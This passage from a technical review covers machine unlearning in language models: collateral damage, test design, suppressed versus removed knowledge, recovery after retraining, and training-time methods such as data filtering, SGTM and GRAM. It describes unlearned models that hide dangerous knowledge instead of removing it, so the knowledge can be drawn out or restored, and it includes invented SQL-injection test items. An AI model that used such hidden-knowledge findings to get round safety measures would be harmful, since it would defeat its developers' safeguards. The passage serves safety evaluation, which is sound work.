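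|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.0% | 23.8 | 7.17 | 17.0% | 47.3 | 7.19 |
| KL-Min | 60.3% | 24.2 | 2.85 | 24.8% | 53.1 | 7.13 |
| NPO | 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 0 | 1.02 |
| PO | 5.4% | 23.4 | 3.96 | 5.6% | 56.9 | 2.67 |
| RMU | 0% | 25.3 | 1.47 | 0% | 44.3 | 1.19 |
| SPAR | 0% | 25.4 | 7.07 | 80.3% | 54.0 | 7.16 |

RMU and PO did severe damage that MMVet didn't detect. MMVet did show NPO's damage, because the score fell to zero. Some of PO's loss was excessive caution, since LLaVA refused about a third of the harmless prompts after PO. KL-Min kept Qwen's quality high but didn't remove anything.

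SPAR, the paper's own repair, keeps common wording out of the unlearning step and trains the model on the forget texts with the content words masked and the image blank. On LLaVA it removed every harmful answer and almost fully preserved quality. On Qwen it made the model answer many more harmful requests than before, possibly because it protected common wording that the model needed for its refusals or for the forgetting itself. The LLaVA test also favours SPAR, because the probe prompts reuse the kind of wording that SPAR protects. Questions with new wording, or a search aimed at the repaired model, would show whether the protection reaches further. The prompts also don't test whether unlearning harms the recognition of similar-looking things, such as tools when the unlearned pictures show weapons.

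### Sampling in the thymus

The immune system faces a similar sampling problem. T cells attack cells that display certain short pieces of protein, called peptides. Each T cell recognizes peptides with a receptor that forms largely at random, so some T cells would attack healthy tissue. In the thymus, developing T cells meet a sample of the body's own peptides, and those that react to them usually die. *Is T Cell Negative Selection a Learning Algorithm?* (Wortel, Keşmir and colleagues, 2020) reports that each T cell meets an estimated 1,000 to 100,000 of these peptides, at least ten times fewer than the body has.

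*Theories and Quantification of Thymic Selection* gives the probability that a T cell escapes removal in the thymus if it recognises only one of the body's peptides. If each cell it meets has probability P of displaying enough of that peptide, the T cell escapes after n meetings with probability (1 − P)^n, which is also the formula behind the 3/n rule. Such a T cell is therefore more likely to survive when the thymus displays its peptide less often.

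Wortel and colleagues asked how an incomplete sample of peptides could still protect the peptides outside it. In their computer model, a receptor reacts to any peptide that matches it at enough adjacent positions. Deleting the receptors that react to the sample therefore also deletes many that would have reacted to similar peptides elsewhere in the body. This works only if receptors are moderately selective. If they react only to perfect matches, just the sampled peptides are protected, and if one matching position is enough, hardly any receptors survive to fight infections.

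Even with realistic breadth, random samples worked poorly. They contained many peptides that delete nearly the same receptors, and they missed unusual peptides whose effect no other peptide in the sample could replace. When samples had less repetition, the surviving receptors were much better at reacting to HIV peptides rather than to the body's own peptides missing from the sample. This result is theoretical, and no experiment has tested it directly. The body also restrains self-reactive T cells outside the thymus.

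The result suggests that tests of an altered model should spread their questions over dissimilar subjects, since the hundredth question about one landmark adds little. The comparison with the thymus fails in one important way, however, because the thymus destroys the cells that react to a peptide in its sample, which also protects similar peptides. A test question offers protection only if the developer acts on the damage it reveals.

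### The heart protein that the tests left out

Tests can miss serious harm when their sample lacks the one item that matters, as happened with a cancer treatment. Researchers engineered T cells to attack MAGE-A3, a protein that many tumours produce but that healthy adults generally produce only in the testes. The first two patients died of heart failure within days, according to *Cardiovascular toxicity and titin cross-reactivity of affinity-enhanced T cells* (2013). Their hearts contained no detectable MAGE-A3. The T cells had most likely recognised a peptide from titin, a muscle protein.

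The T cells had not reacted to many kinds of healthy cell in extensive safety tests, according to *Identification of a Titin-Derived HLA-A1–Presented Peptide as a Cross-Reactive Target* (Cameron, Gerry and colleagues, 2013). But standard cell cultures contain no detectable titin, and the T cells don't react to the mouse version of the peptide, so tests on mice would have missed the danger too. In tests after the deaths, the T cells still didn't react to 38 samples of ordinary cultured heart cells, but they did attack heart cells grown from stem cells, which beat in the dish and produce titin.

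*Cancer Therapy With TCR-Engineered T Cells* describes another trial, in which three of nine patients suffered severe damage to the nervous system and two of them died, probably because some healthy brain cells produced MAGE-A12. Unlike titin, which only resembled the intended target, MAGE-A12 was one of the proteins the T cells were designed to recognise.

The two cases need different remedies. A more selective treatment can help against a lookalike. *Direct molecular mimicry enables off-target cardiovascular toxicity by an enhanced affinity TCR* (Raman, Rizkallah and colleagues, 2016) used the receptor's structure to design versions that distinguish the two peptides better. In *Generation of T cells with reduced off-target cross-reactivities by engineering co-signalling receptors*, removing a helper protein called CD8 stopped the T cells from reacting to titin without weakening their response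 to MAGE-A3. Neither change would protect healthy cells that display the target itself.

Unlearning can cause some damage that no method could avoid and some that a more precise method could. Damage is unavoidable when a harmless answer depends on the removed knowledge. For example, a model that forgets how a virus spreads may no longer be able to advise a hospital on infection control, so the developer has to narrow the target or accept the loss. A more precise method could avoid the damage when a model made to forget the space shuttle Challenger also fails on questions about Challenger Deep, the deepest known part of the ocean.

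Cameron and colleagues' method for finding titin is also useful for test design. They first looked for peptides similar to the target, EVDPIGHLY, in which each letter stands for an amino acid. The T cells reacted to none of the 15 they tested. They then replaced each amino acid in the target in turn and measured the reaction. Replacements at positions 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9 weakened it greatly, so they searched protein databases for EXDPIXXXY, where X can be any amino acid. This led them to titin's ESDPIVAQY, which matches the target only at the five positions, out of nine, that are important for receptor recognition.

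A tester can vary a failed question by changing its subject, main verb, sentence form or language one at a time. If the failure disappears when one element changes, that element is probably part of the cause, and the tester can look for harmless questions that share it. KL divergence from the original model needs no reference answer, so the tester can apply it to any variation.

Questions are more difficult to vary systematically than peptides, because they have no fixed positions and changing one word can alter the whole meaning or make the question harder. Unlearning can also change millions of weights and cause several unrelated kinds of damage, while the T cells in the trial shared one receptor, so a developer who finds one pattern of damage still has to look for others. But before anyone uses the altered model, the developer can compare it with the original on any question.

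### A test plan for one removal

Suppose a developer wants a coding model to forget how to carry out SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website's form. The results below are invented.

Before unlearning, the developer saves the original model and decides how much removal is necessary and how much loss is acceptable in each group of questions. Pairs like those of Kale and Harris can supply the same-topic group, and a predictor like that of Su and colleagues can suggest which subjects need more questions. The developer keeps only questions that the original model answers well on three separate tries. This filter does not apply to the general group, which has to remain a random sample of the requests that the original model handles well. The developer sets aside half of each group until the method's settings are final, and the table shows the results on that half.

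| Group | Example | Questions | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Write an input that gets past this login form. | 300 | 285 |
| Needs the target | Why does this login code let an attacker in? | 300 | 120 |
| Same topic | How do I pass a customer's name safely to a query? | 300 | 9 |
| Same form | Write an input that makes this function return zero. | 300 | 3 |
| Same words | How do I inject a dependency into a class? | 300 | 60 |
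| Similar internal vectors | The nearest of 100,000 harmless questions | 300 | 12 |
| General | A random user request | 1,000 | 0 |

A judge scores free-form answers without knowing which model produced them. As a control, the developer also runs the same unlearning procedure on an unrelated forget set of the same size, much as concept-erasure tests remove random directions. If the control model also fails three of the same-form questions, those failures aren't specific to SQL injection.

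The general group had no failures, which gives a limit of 0.3%. If the developer calculates such limits for all six non-target groups, the chance that at least one is too low rises to about 26%. For groups without failures, using 4.8/n instead of 3/n restores 95% confidence that all six limits hold, and raises the general group's limit to 0.48%.

The 120 failures in the second row involve legitimate uses of the targeted knowledge, because explaining the flaw requires knowing how the attack works. The developer could remove only the ability to write working attacks and keep the ability to explain weaknesses. If that isn't safe enough, the developer should list the loss in the model's documentation as a known limitation.

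The 60 same-words failures point to a lookalike. "Dependency injection" is an ordinary programming technique that has nothing to do with attacks. The developer varies one of the failed questions:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How do I inject a dependency into a class? | Fails |
| How do I inject a dependency into a module? | Fails |
| How do I pass a dependency into a class? | Passes |
| How do nurses inject a vaccine? | Fails |

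The word "inject" seems to cause the failures, whatever the subject. The developer therefore writes 300 new questions about vaccines, fuel injection, injection moulding and so on, and the model fails 120 of them, or 40%. If such questions make up 0.2% of user requests, they add 0.08 percentage points to the overall failure rate, or 8,000 bad answers a day at ten million daily requests. A random test of 1,000 questions would still show none of these failures about 45% of the time, so the clean general result did not rule them out.

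The developer next runs an automated search, with the same number of attempts on the unlearned model and on the control. Unlike the search by Ko and colleagues, this one rewards a question only if the original model answers it well. Suppose the search finds that the unlearned model fails on surnames such as O'Brien, perhaps because many SQL injection attacks contain an apostrophe. The questions it found can't provide a failure rate, so the developer writes new ones about names with apostrophes, without checking in advance which fail, and measures the rate on those.

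After any repair, the developer tests every group again, including the target group, with questions that weren't part of the repair. The target group is included because a repair can bring back the removed knowledge. The developer also has to rerun the search on the repaired model. If it finds a new kind of failure, the developer tests the pre-repair model with the same questions to learn whether the repair caused the damage or the earlier search missed it.

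## Does low damage mean that the knowledge was only hidden?

An altered model may pass every test for damage because the method left the target knowledge in place along with the neighbouring knowledge. Blocking an answer at the output, for instance, can change little inside the model. *Suppression* stops a model from giving an answer that it could still work out, while *removal* takes away the knowledge it would need. In the small networks that Samanta and colleagues studied, a feature's output could fall to nearly nothing while the feature stayed in the compressed vector.

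A trade-off curve can't be used to distinguish suppression from removal if it measures removal by counting wrong answers. Suppose unlearning lowers a model's score on 1,000 four-option questions from 60% to 26%, and its general accuracy by only one point. Guessing would give 25%, so the model seems to have lost 97% of its lead over guessing, with little collateral damage. But on a different test, the model might still rate the right answer as most probable for 400 of the 600 questions it used to get right. By that measure, the method has removed only about a third of the knowledge.

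In an early example from 2024, the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* reported that a method called CUT had reduced accuracy on dangerous questions to chance and left general accuracy "nearly untouched". A method could produce both scores by removing only the dangerous knowledge, or by leaving it in the model and blocking access to it.

### Models built to hide their knowledge

*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) examines which tests can detect suppression, using models that certainly still held the facts they no longer output. Kaleem taught two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, the birth cities of 108 invented people, then used NPO to make them unlearn 48 of these. In some versions, only the upper layers could change, so whatever the lower layers had encoded about the 48 people stayed the same. A retrained reference model never learned about the 48 people.

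The models built to hide the facts passed the usual tests. They named the right city about as rarely as the reference did, even when Kaleem reworded the questions, and their perplexity on general text rose little. When NPO could change the whole network, Qwen3's perplexity had usually risen by more than 20% by the time it reached the same level of forgetting. On a trade-off curve, the models that had certainly kept the facts would therefore look better than these NPO models.

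The hiding models' low damage partly reflects the choice of test. Kaleem also assigned cities to 48 people whom no model had learned about. The hiding models typically gave those cities a probability more than 20,000 times lower than the reference did. There was no knowledge to lose, but the suppression had evidently spread to other questions of the same form. Perplexity on general text didn't reveal this.

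Kaleem then compared the models with the reference on three more measures. The figures are AUROCs, where 0.5 means the measure can't distinguish a model from one that never learned the facts. RMU reached the required level of forgetting only on Qwen3.

| Measure | Built to hide the facts | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well a linear classifier can read the city from the last layer's vectors | 0.81–0.89 | 0.52–0.62 | 0.50 |
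| How readily the model regains the facts | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.69 | 0.82 |
| Probability of the right city | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

All three measures detect the models built to hide the facts, but they give different results for NPO and RMU. The classifier detects little or no trace of the facts after either method. The second measure detects some trace after both, and about as much after RMU as in the models built to hide the facts.

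The low values in the last row mean that the unlearned models gave the right city a lower probability than a model never trained on the person. Missing knowledge alone wouldn't produce this, because a model that never linked the person to that city wouldn't single it out for a lower probability. General damage explains part of the drop, but the probabilities fell further for the unlearned people than for the 48 whom no model had learned about. The measure requires only output probabilities and a retrained reference model for comparison. All of these results come from small models and newly taught facts with one-word answers, so they may not apply to knowledge that a large model learned from thousands of documents.

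### Fourteen of 23 models

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested public models to which other developers had applied unlearning methods to remove cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported the main figures in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026). The questions came from the cybersecurity part of WMDP, which has 1,987 multiple-choice questions. In the standard test, the model picks a letter from A to D, and some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap also left out the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the answers themselves. 14 of the 23 models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before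 unlearning.

The two scores can differ because, to pick a letter, the model has to recognise the right answer and also connect it with its letter. A method that disrupts only this connection can bring the multiple-choice score down to chance.

The count of 14 is a rough measure of how much knowledge remained. A model that still favours the right answer on 51% of the questions it knew counts the same as one that does so on 95%. Some right answers are also easy to guess from the wording of the options, so even a model retrained without the cybersecurity texts would probably score above 25%. The other nine models may still have the knowledge, though, because a method that disrupts the model whenever the input is about cybersecurity would lower both scores.

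Other studies had similar findings. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) found that information could still be available in a model that seemed, on standard tests, to have forgotten it. *Erase or Hide?* (ICLR 2026) found that widely used methods create neurons that work against the target knowledge but leave that knowledge in place.

### Disruption by subject and suppression in late layers

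Shone and Dunlap found two main ways in which the models hid answers. In some models, reading cybersecurity text triggered a disturbance in the internal computation. The methods that looked most successful on the standard test worked this way. A 2024 post, *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, had already described RMU similarly, as flooding the model's internal vectors with "junk" when the text is about a dangerous subject.

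In models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR (a method meant to make removal hard to undo), the answer seemed to form partway through the layers and then be suppressed near the output. A group of neurons that had been active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active, and up to several hundred times as active with TAR. In Kaleem's NPO results on Qwen3, however, the right answer was already less probable in the middle layers than in the reference model, so the suppression wasn't confined to the last few layers.

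These mechanisms would probably also disrupt answers to harmless questions on the same subject, though this is an inference. If cybersecurity text triggers the disruption, a question such as "How should a website store its users' passwords?" is likely to trigger it too. The model would fail the question despite still having the knowledge to answer it, while questions about history or cooking would be unaffected. This prediction fits Ataee and Triantafillou's results for RMU, where perplexity rose sharply on harmless text from the same fields but not on Wikipedia text.

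But the disruption needn't affect every harmless question. In Kale and Harris's tests, Llama kept most of its helpfulness on harmless uses of a concept after RMU, perhaps because training on those uses during unlearning taught the model when not to react.

Suppression near the output should depend more on the answer than on the subject of the question. For example, both attackers and network administrators use the program Wireshark to inspect traffic. If unlearning makes the word "Wireshark" less likely, an administrator who asks how to diagnose a slow connection may get a worse answer, while a question about choosing a strong password could be unaffected. The damage could also extend beyond cybersecurity. The neurons involved were active on all kinds of text, so if their activity also rises on other subjects, answers there will get worse. This might help explain why gradient ascent damaged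 text on unrelated topics in the experiments by Su and colleagues.

Hidden knowledge therefore doesn't always come with low damage, since either mechanism can spoil harmless answers and leave the dangerous knowledge in the weights.

### Damage is not proof of removal either

Ataee and Triantafillou also tried to restore accuracy on the dangerous questions in four models and measured how much returned. On Llama-3.1-8B, the three versions with damage throughout the model regained at most 1.2 percentage points. On Zephyr, two damaged versions, unlearned with RMU and a method called RSV, regained 28 and 27 points after starting near chance. Severe damage therefore accompanied lasting removal on Llama-3.1-8B but not on Zephyr. The versions that unlearning had hardly changed regained almost nothing because they had lost little accuracy.

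Methods with equal scores on the target can also differ in how deeply they remove the knowledge. Das and Roy compared several methods after each had lowered WMDP accuracy to about 40%. The capability returned with every method under strong enough intervention, though generally more slowly with their own, LOCUS. They describe this as increased resistance to recovery, not permanent deletion.

Some methods combine low damage with results that are hard to explain by hiding alone. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) studied models that take both images and text, and trained them separately to lose knowledge and to refuse. Without the training aimed at knowledge, the model still refused reliably but did better when it had to choose an answer, so its refusals had hidden knowledge it still had. With both kinds of training, accuracy on four-option questions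 was 27.7%, close to chance, and four attempts to draw out the answers failed. This is good evidence that the knowledge was not simply blocked, although another attempt might have succeeded.

CIR also did little measured damage, and it kept more of its effect than rival methods did. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found that removal designed into training also lasted, whereas a method applied after training only suppressed the knowledge. Low damage is therefore a reason to check for hidden knowledge, but it doesn't establish that any is there.

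### When suppression is enough

For a hosted model, a developer could reasonably argue that it doesn't matter whether knowledge is hidden or removed if users never get the answer, since the operator keeps the weights and users see only the model's text. If suppression reliably stops dangerous answers and spares harmless ones, it does what the operator wants, possibly with less collateral damage than removal. The operator can also combine it with filters and revise it if users find a problem.

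Even then, the tests have to resemble ordinary use. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026), single-question tests may overstate how much a model has forgotten when it is used in a longer conversation. Results changed little between the two settings for RMU, but changed more for methods based on gradient ascent and NPO.

Suppression isn't enough if the developer publishes the weights or lets customers train the model further, because other people can then change the part that does the suppressing. It also isn't enough for deleting personal data, because a model that doesn't give someone's address may still store it, and an unnaturally low probability for the address may reveal that it was in the training data. Barez and colleagues consider privacy and legal compliance the most viable use of unlearning, since the developer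 can identify the data to remove.

In the third case, a developer wants to argue that a model is safe because it lacks certain knowledge. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a 2024 post, argues that removing some information could make a takeover by early transformative AI less likely. A model that had only stopped stating such information might still use it to plan or write code. None of the techniques tested for that post removed a significant fraction of the information from the weights.

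### Depth, breadth and damage

The usual comparison of removal and damage needs to split removal in two.

| Measure | What it asks | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Is the knowledge gone, or only blocked? | Answer probabilities, internal vectors and resistance to recovery, compared with a retrained reference |
| Breadth | How much of the target does the change cover? | Rewordings, other languages, entailed facts and questions that combine several facts |
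| Damage | What else did the model lose? | Neighbouring and distant knowledge, compared with the original model or a retrained reference |

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) uses a similar scheme, with separate scores for forgetting, resistance to recovery and remaining usefulness. Its forgetting score for multi-hop questions is

1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before).

If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, the score is 0.75. Dividing by the original accuracy prevents a method from getting credit for questions the model could never answer.

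Training a model to refuse a whole subject can cover thousands of questions without removing any of the knowledge behind them. Removing the knowledge itself is easier to attempt one fact at a time, but even that can take a lot of work. 新智元 reported that 15 of the 18 facts in the neuron study each required changes to between 44 and 273 neurons. Sondej and Yang's example of the capital of France also suggests that removing a fact in one language may leave it in another.

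In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Disabling the neuron to remove knowledge of the tool could weaken the answer about the Gospel, although each answer probably depends on many other neurons too. Blocking the tool's name only in text about passwords would spare the Gospel answer but leave the knowledge of the tool in the model.

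In Wang and colleagues' comparison of erasure methods for image generators, far fewer indirect prompts brought back the erased concept after STEREO than after SEOT, but STEREO damaged neighbouring concepts much more. Neither result shows how deep the erasure went, so a developer who plans to publish the weights would have to measure that separately before choosing between the two methods.

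## Can training make knowledge easier to remove cleanly?

Editing, unlearning and concept erasure all start from a model that has already learned the target along with everything else. A developer who knows in advance what a model should lack can instead leave the target out of the training data, or train the model to store it in a part that the developer can later delete.

### Filtering the training data

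*Data filtering* removes documents about the target before training starts. A perfect filter would produce the retrained reference itself, with no later change to the weights that could affect neighbouring knowledge. Measured against that reference, collateral damage comes from harmless documents that the filter discards by mistake, because the model never learns what they would have taught. Some of the target also remains if the filter misses harmful documents.

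Even a perfect filter leaves a model with less harmless knowledge than a model trained on everything. A paper on making a virus more infectious also explains ordinary virology, so filtering out the paper keeps the model from learning either from it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a keyword filter to discard harmful documents. On a test set, the filter discarded 98% of the harmful documents (its recall), but only 44% of the documents it discarded were harmful (its precision). At those rates, for every 1,000 harmful documents, it would discard 980 and miss 20, and it would also discard about 1,250 harmless ones.

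The ratio was probably much worse in the real training data, because precision depends on how common harmful documents are, and they made up more than a third of the test set. In the main training data, the keyword filter flagged 8.42% of documents, while a more careful classifier removed only the 0.94% it rated more likely harmful than not. If the classifier made no mistakes, the keyword filter flagged about eight harmless documents for each harmful one.

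### General ability and nearby biology

O'Brien and colleagues wanted models that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from the papers in WMDP's biology forget set. Their filter flagged any document that contained at least two of these terms. Some terms, such as "filoviruses", point to dangerous pathogens, but others, such as "bioinformatics" and "memory b cells", are common in harmless biology.

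The strong filter discarded every flagged document. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens of training, but in a final stage of 50 billion tokens it kept flagged documents that the classifier labeled safe. O'Brien and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on each version of the data, for the same number of tokens.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
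|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Dangerous biology, each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the model had to rate each answer separately, filtering lowered its accuracy on dangerous biology to about chance. General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test of predicting the last word of a passage, so it is poor evidence that filtering improved the model.

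The strong filter lowered MMLU by 1.7 points and the weak filter by only 0.1, which is consistent with the damage coming from discarded harmless documents. But another model, which used the classifier in both stages and so lost fewer harmless documents, scored 43.9%, so differences of about a point may be chance.

There is less evidence about the effects on nearby biology. O'Brien and colleagues plot accuracy on school and college biology separately and describe the effects on general performance as minor, but their claim of no damage covers only unrelated abilities. They also exclude virology and medical genetics from both the biology and non-biology scores because those subjects overlap with the target. These are the closest harmless subjects, and a loss there would barely change the MMLU average.

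The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on dangerous biology, but could still use this information when it appeared in the prompt. In the version published at ICLR 2026, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the training data, but not for broad tendencies such as toxic language.

### Cutting passages instead of documents

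A filter can lose less harmless text by removing only the harmful parts of a document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medicine as the knowledge to remove and biology as the related knowledge to keep. Their classifier rated every token. Training then skipped the medical tokens when updating the weights, and in one version also replaced them with a placeholder.

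Among models with 521 million parameters that lost the same amount of medical knowledge, filtering tokens did less damage to knowledge of biology than filtering whole documents. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering reduced accuracy on two sets of medical exam questions to about chance. Accuracy still fell slightly on biology, the subject closest to medicine, but not on more distant subjects. Stricter filter settings removed more medical knowledge but also made the models worse at everything else.

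Filtering became more effective as the models grew. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

Protein models allow a test of data filtering with labels from a biological database instead of a text classifier's predictions. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters to predict hidden parts of proteins, with and without viral proteins in the training data. At 650 million parameters, filtering raised the prediction loss on viral proteins by 0.36 to 0.44. The loss on other proteins changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size.

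Maiwald and colleagues conclude that the models learn little about other proteins from viral ones. That makes viral proteins an easy case for clean removal, whereas knowledge of chemistry and medicine probably depends much more on knowledge of biology. Further training on the missing protein families restored the lost ability, at a cost of no more than about $80 for the largest model.

### Selective Gradient Masking

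*Gradient routing*, a technique from 2024, keeps the target text in the training data but controls which weights it can change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which works as follows:

1. In every layer, the developer reserves a few MLP neurons and attention heads for the target. Attention heads are the parallel units that carry out the attention step.
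2. On text labelled as target, the model uses all its weights to make predictions, but training changes only the reserved weights.
3. On text labelled as harmless, the reserved weights are switched off, and training changes only the ordinary ones. This teaches the model to work without the reserved part.
4. On unlabelled text, the model uses all its weights, and training can change any of them.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

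Harmless text needs few labels. In the main experiment, 90% of it went into the unlabelled group.

### Absorption

The unlabelled group will also contain target text that the classifier missed. Under data filtering, the model learns from this text as usual, but under SGTM, much of what it learns from the text still ends up in the reserved part, an effect called *absorption*.

A simplified example shows why this can happen. Suppose the model needs a score of 10 to predict a fact, and the reserved part already supplies 9 because it has learned the fact from labelled text, leaving an error of 1. Under a squared-error loss, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the error, so an unlabelled text that states the fact pushes the ordinary weights only a tenth as hard as it would if the error were 10. The ordinary weights therefore learn little of the fact, and deleting the reserved part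 removes most of it.

Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in small models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. In one case, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model whose training data included 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. The share that leaked into the ordinary weights fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

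Shilov and colleagues also compared how strongly Spanish and English text pushed on the weights when nothing restricted either language. Spanish pushed much harder than English on the reserved weights, but the two pushed almost equally hard on the ordinary weights. The strength of the push therefore can't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked, and they suggest that its direction matters too.

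### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. SGTM reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. They compared it with a weak filter, which discarded only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also discarded articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Every model trained for the same number of steps.

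The researchers plotted biology loss against loss on other knowledge as training went on. The comparison matters because a model can be bad at biology simply because it is poorly trained. SGTM's curve lay above both filters' curves, meaning that it had removed more biology knowledge at any given level of general knowledge, such as history and geography. The same was true when biology was compared with the three subjects adjacent to it.

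The results at the end of training were more mixed. SGTM removed the most biology, but its model finished slightly worse than the unfiltered model on general knowledge, which Shilov and colleagues estimate as a 6% loss in computing efficiency. The models trained with either filter finished slightly better than the unfiltered model, since they had used the time saved on biology to train on other topics. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore get better general knowledge from either filter than from SGTM.

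SGTM kept more knowledge of adjacent subjects than the strict filter but less than the weak one, and it removed more biology than either. Absorption may partly explain the loss of adjacent knowledge. It presumably depends on how similar a text is to the target, not on whether the text is harmful, so an unlabelled article on antibiotics could also leave some of its content in the reserved part.

SGTM's removal was hard to reverse. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to return to the unfiltered model's level, the same number as the strictly filtered model. A model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million.

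The experiments were small, so much remains unproven. Models of this size do too poorly on tests such as WMDP for their scores to mean much, so Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text. Biology stood in for dangerous knowledge and probably made up a larger share of the data than real dangerous text would. No one has yet shown that a few labelled documents would be enough to start absorption in a far larger model.

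### One module for each subject

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which Roland and colleagues at AE Studio developed with Anthropic, extends the idea to several subjects and larger models. It adds a small MLP module to every layer for each dual-use subject (one with both harmful and beneficial uses). Virology text always trains the virology module but changes the shared weights in only some batches, about half in the main experiment. Deleting a module removes knowledge of its subject, so one training run with four modules gives 16 possible versions of the model, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each.

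Roland and colleagues score a model by its *compute ratio*, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needs to predict the same text equally well. A ratio of 1 means no loss. They first tested GRAM on children's stories, with four removable story topics. MaxEnt is an unlearning method applied after training. The last column gives the ratio after an attempt to restore the removed topics.

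| Method | General | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came close to filtering on every measure. The ratios for removed topics are high even for the filtered models, because a model trained on other kinds of children's stories can learn most of what it needs to predict the removed kind.

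Letting the removable topics change the shared weights more often improved the model's general knowledge but left more of the removed topics behind. When they could never change those weights, the ratio was 0.90 for general text, 0.88 for kept topics and 0.69 for removed ones. When they always could, the ratios were 0.97, 1.04 and 0.89. Training with modules therefore still involves a trade-off between removal and retention, but it gives the developer a way to control it.

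The next test used models with 800 million parameters and four more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. GRAM again roughly matched filtering. In a version with 400 million parameters and labels on only half of the data, GRAM removed the subjects much better than filtering, with a ratio of 0.60 against 0.85, but did slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99. Roland and colleagues attribute the better removal to absorption, but have not tested this directly.

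Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models lost more knowledge of the removed subjects, while the damage to retained knowledge stayed small. The largest model is about 20 times the size of the Wikipedia model, so these results are the best evidence so far that routing works beyond very small models. But they trained each of the two largest sizes only once, and performance on the retained subject was anomalous at 5 billion parameters.

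The tests provide little evidence about closely related subjects, because they cover only general text and the subjects of the other modules, such as nuclear physics, which is far from virology. A separate score for harmless microbiology or immunology would be more informative. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the results are preliminary, and the company has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

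### A removable part for each article

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) tested neighbouring facts more directly. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles so that each article could be removed separately. Every layer has 500 shared neurons, which are always active, and a pool of 8,000 others. For each article, the model uses the shared neurons and a random set of 100 from the pool, determined by the article's title. These sets can overlap. Facts found in only one article tend to collect in that article's set, while facts repeated across many articles tend to collect in the shared neurons.

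To remove an article, the developer stops the model from using that article's set. In the tests, the model used the set of the most similar article instead. It lost most of the facts found only in the removed article and kept those also found in other articles, much like a model retrained without the article. With gradient ascent and NPO, recall of the shared facts fell about as fast as recall of the facts found only in the article. The model with sets averaged 56.0% on four general benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for a standard model.

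These tests switched the neurons off without deleting them, which would not be enough for a developer who publishes the weights. Permanent deletion could do more damage, because each neuron in the pool is shared by about 75,000 articles (6 million × 100/8,000). Deleting one article's set of neurons would remove only about 1% of any other article's set, but the damage could build up over thousands of requests. The developer also has to choose the removable units before training, and a request to remove one person's details from hundreds of articles doesn't match any single set.

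### When harmful and harmless uses need the same knowledge

All of these methods need a boundary between what to remove and what to keep, and sometimes none exists. Deleting a set of facts blocks a harmful task if the task requires at least one of them, and it does no damage if harmless tasks require none of them. Both are possible only if the harmful task requires a fact that no harmless task requires.

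For example, attackers and defenders both need to know how SQL injection works. If training stores this knowledge in a removable module, deleting the module makes the model worse at defence. Storing it in the shared weights instead leaves it available to attackers. Better labels don't help, because "attack" and "defence" would both be correct labels for this knowledge.

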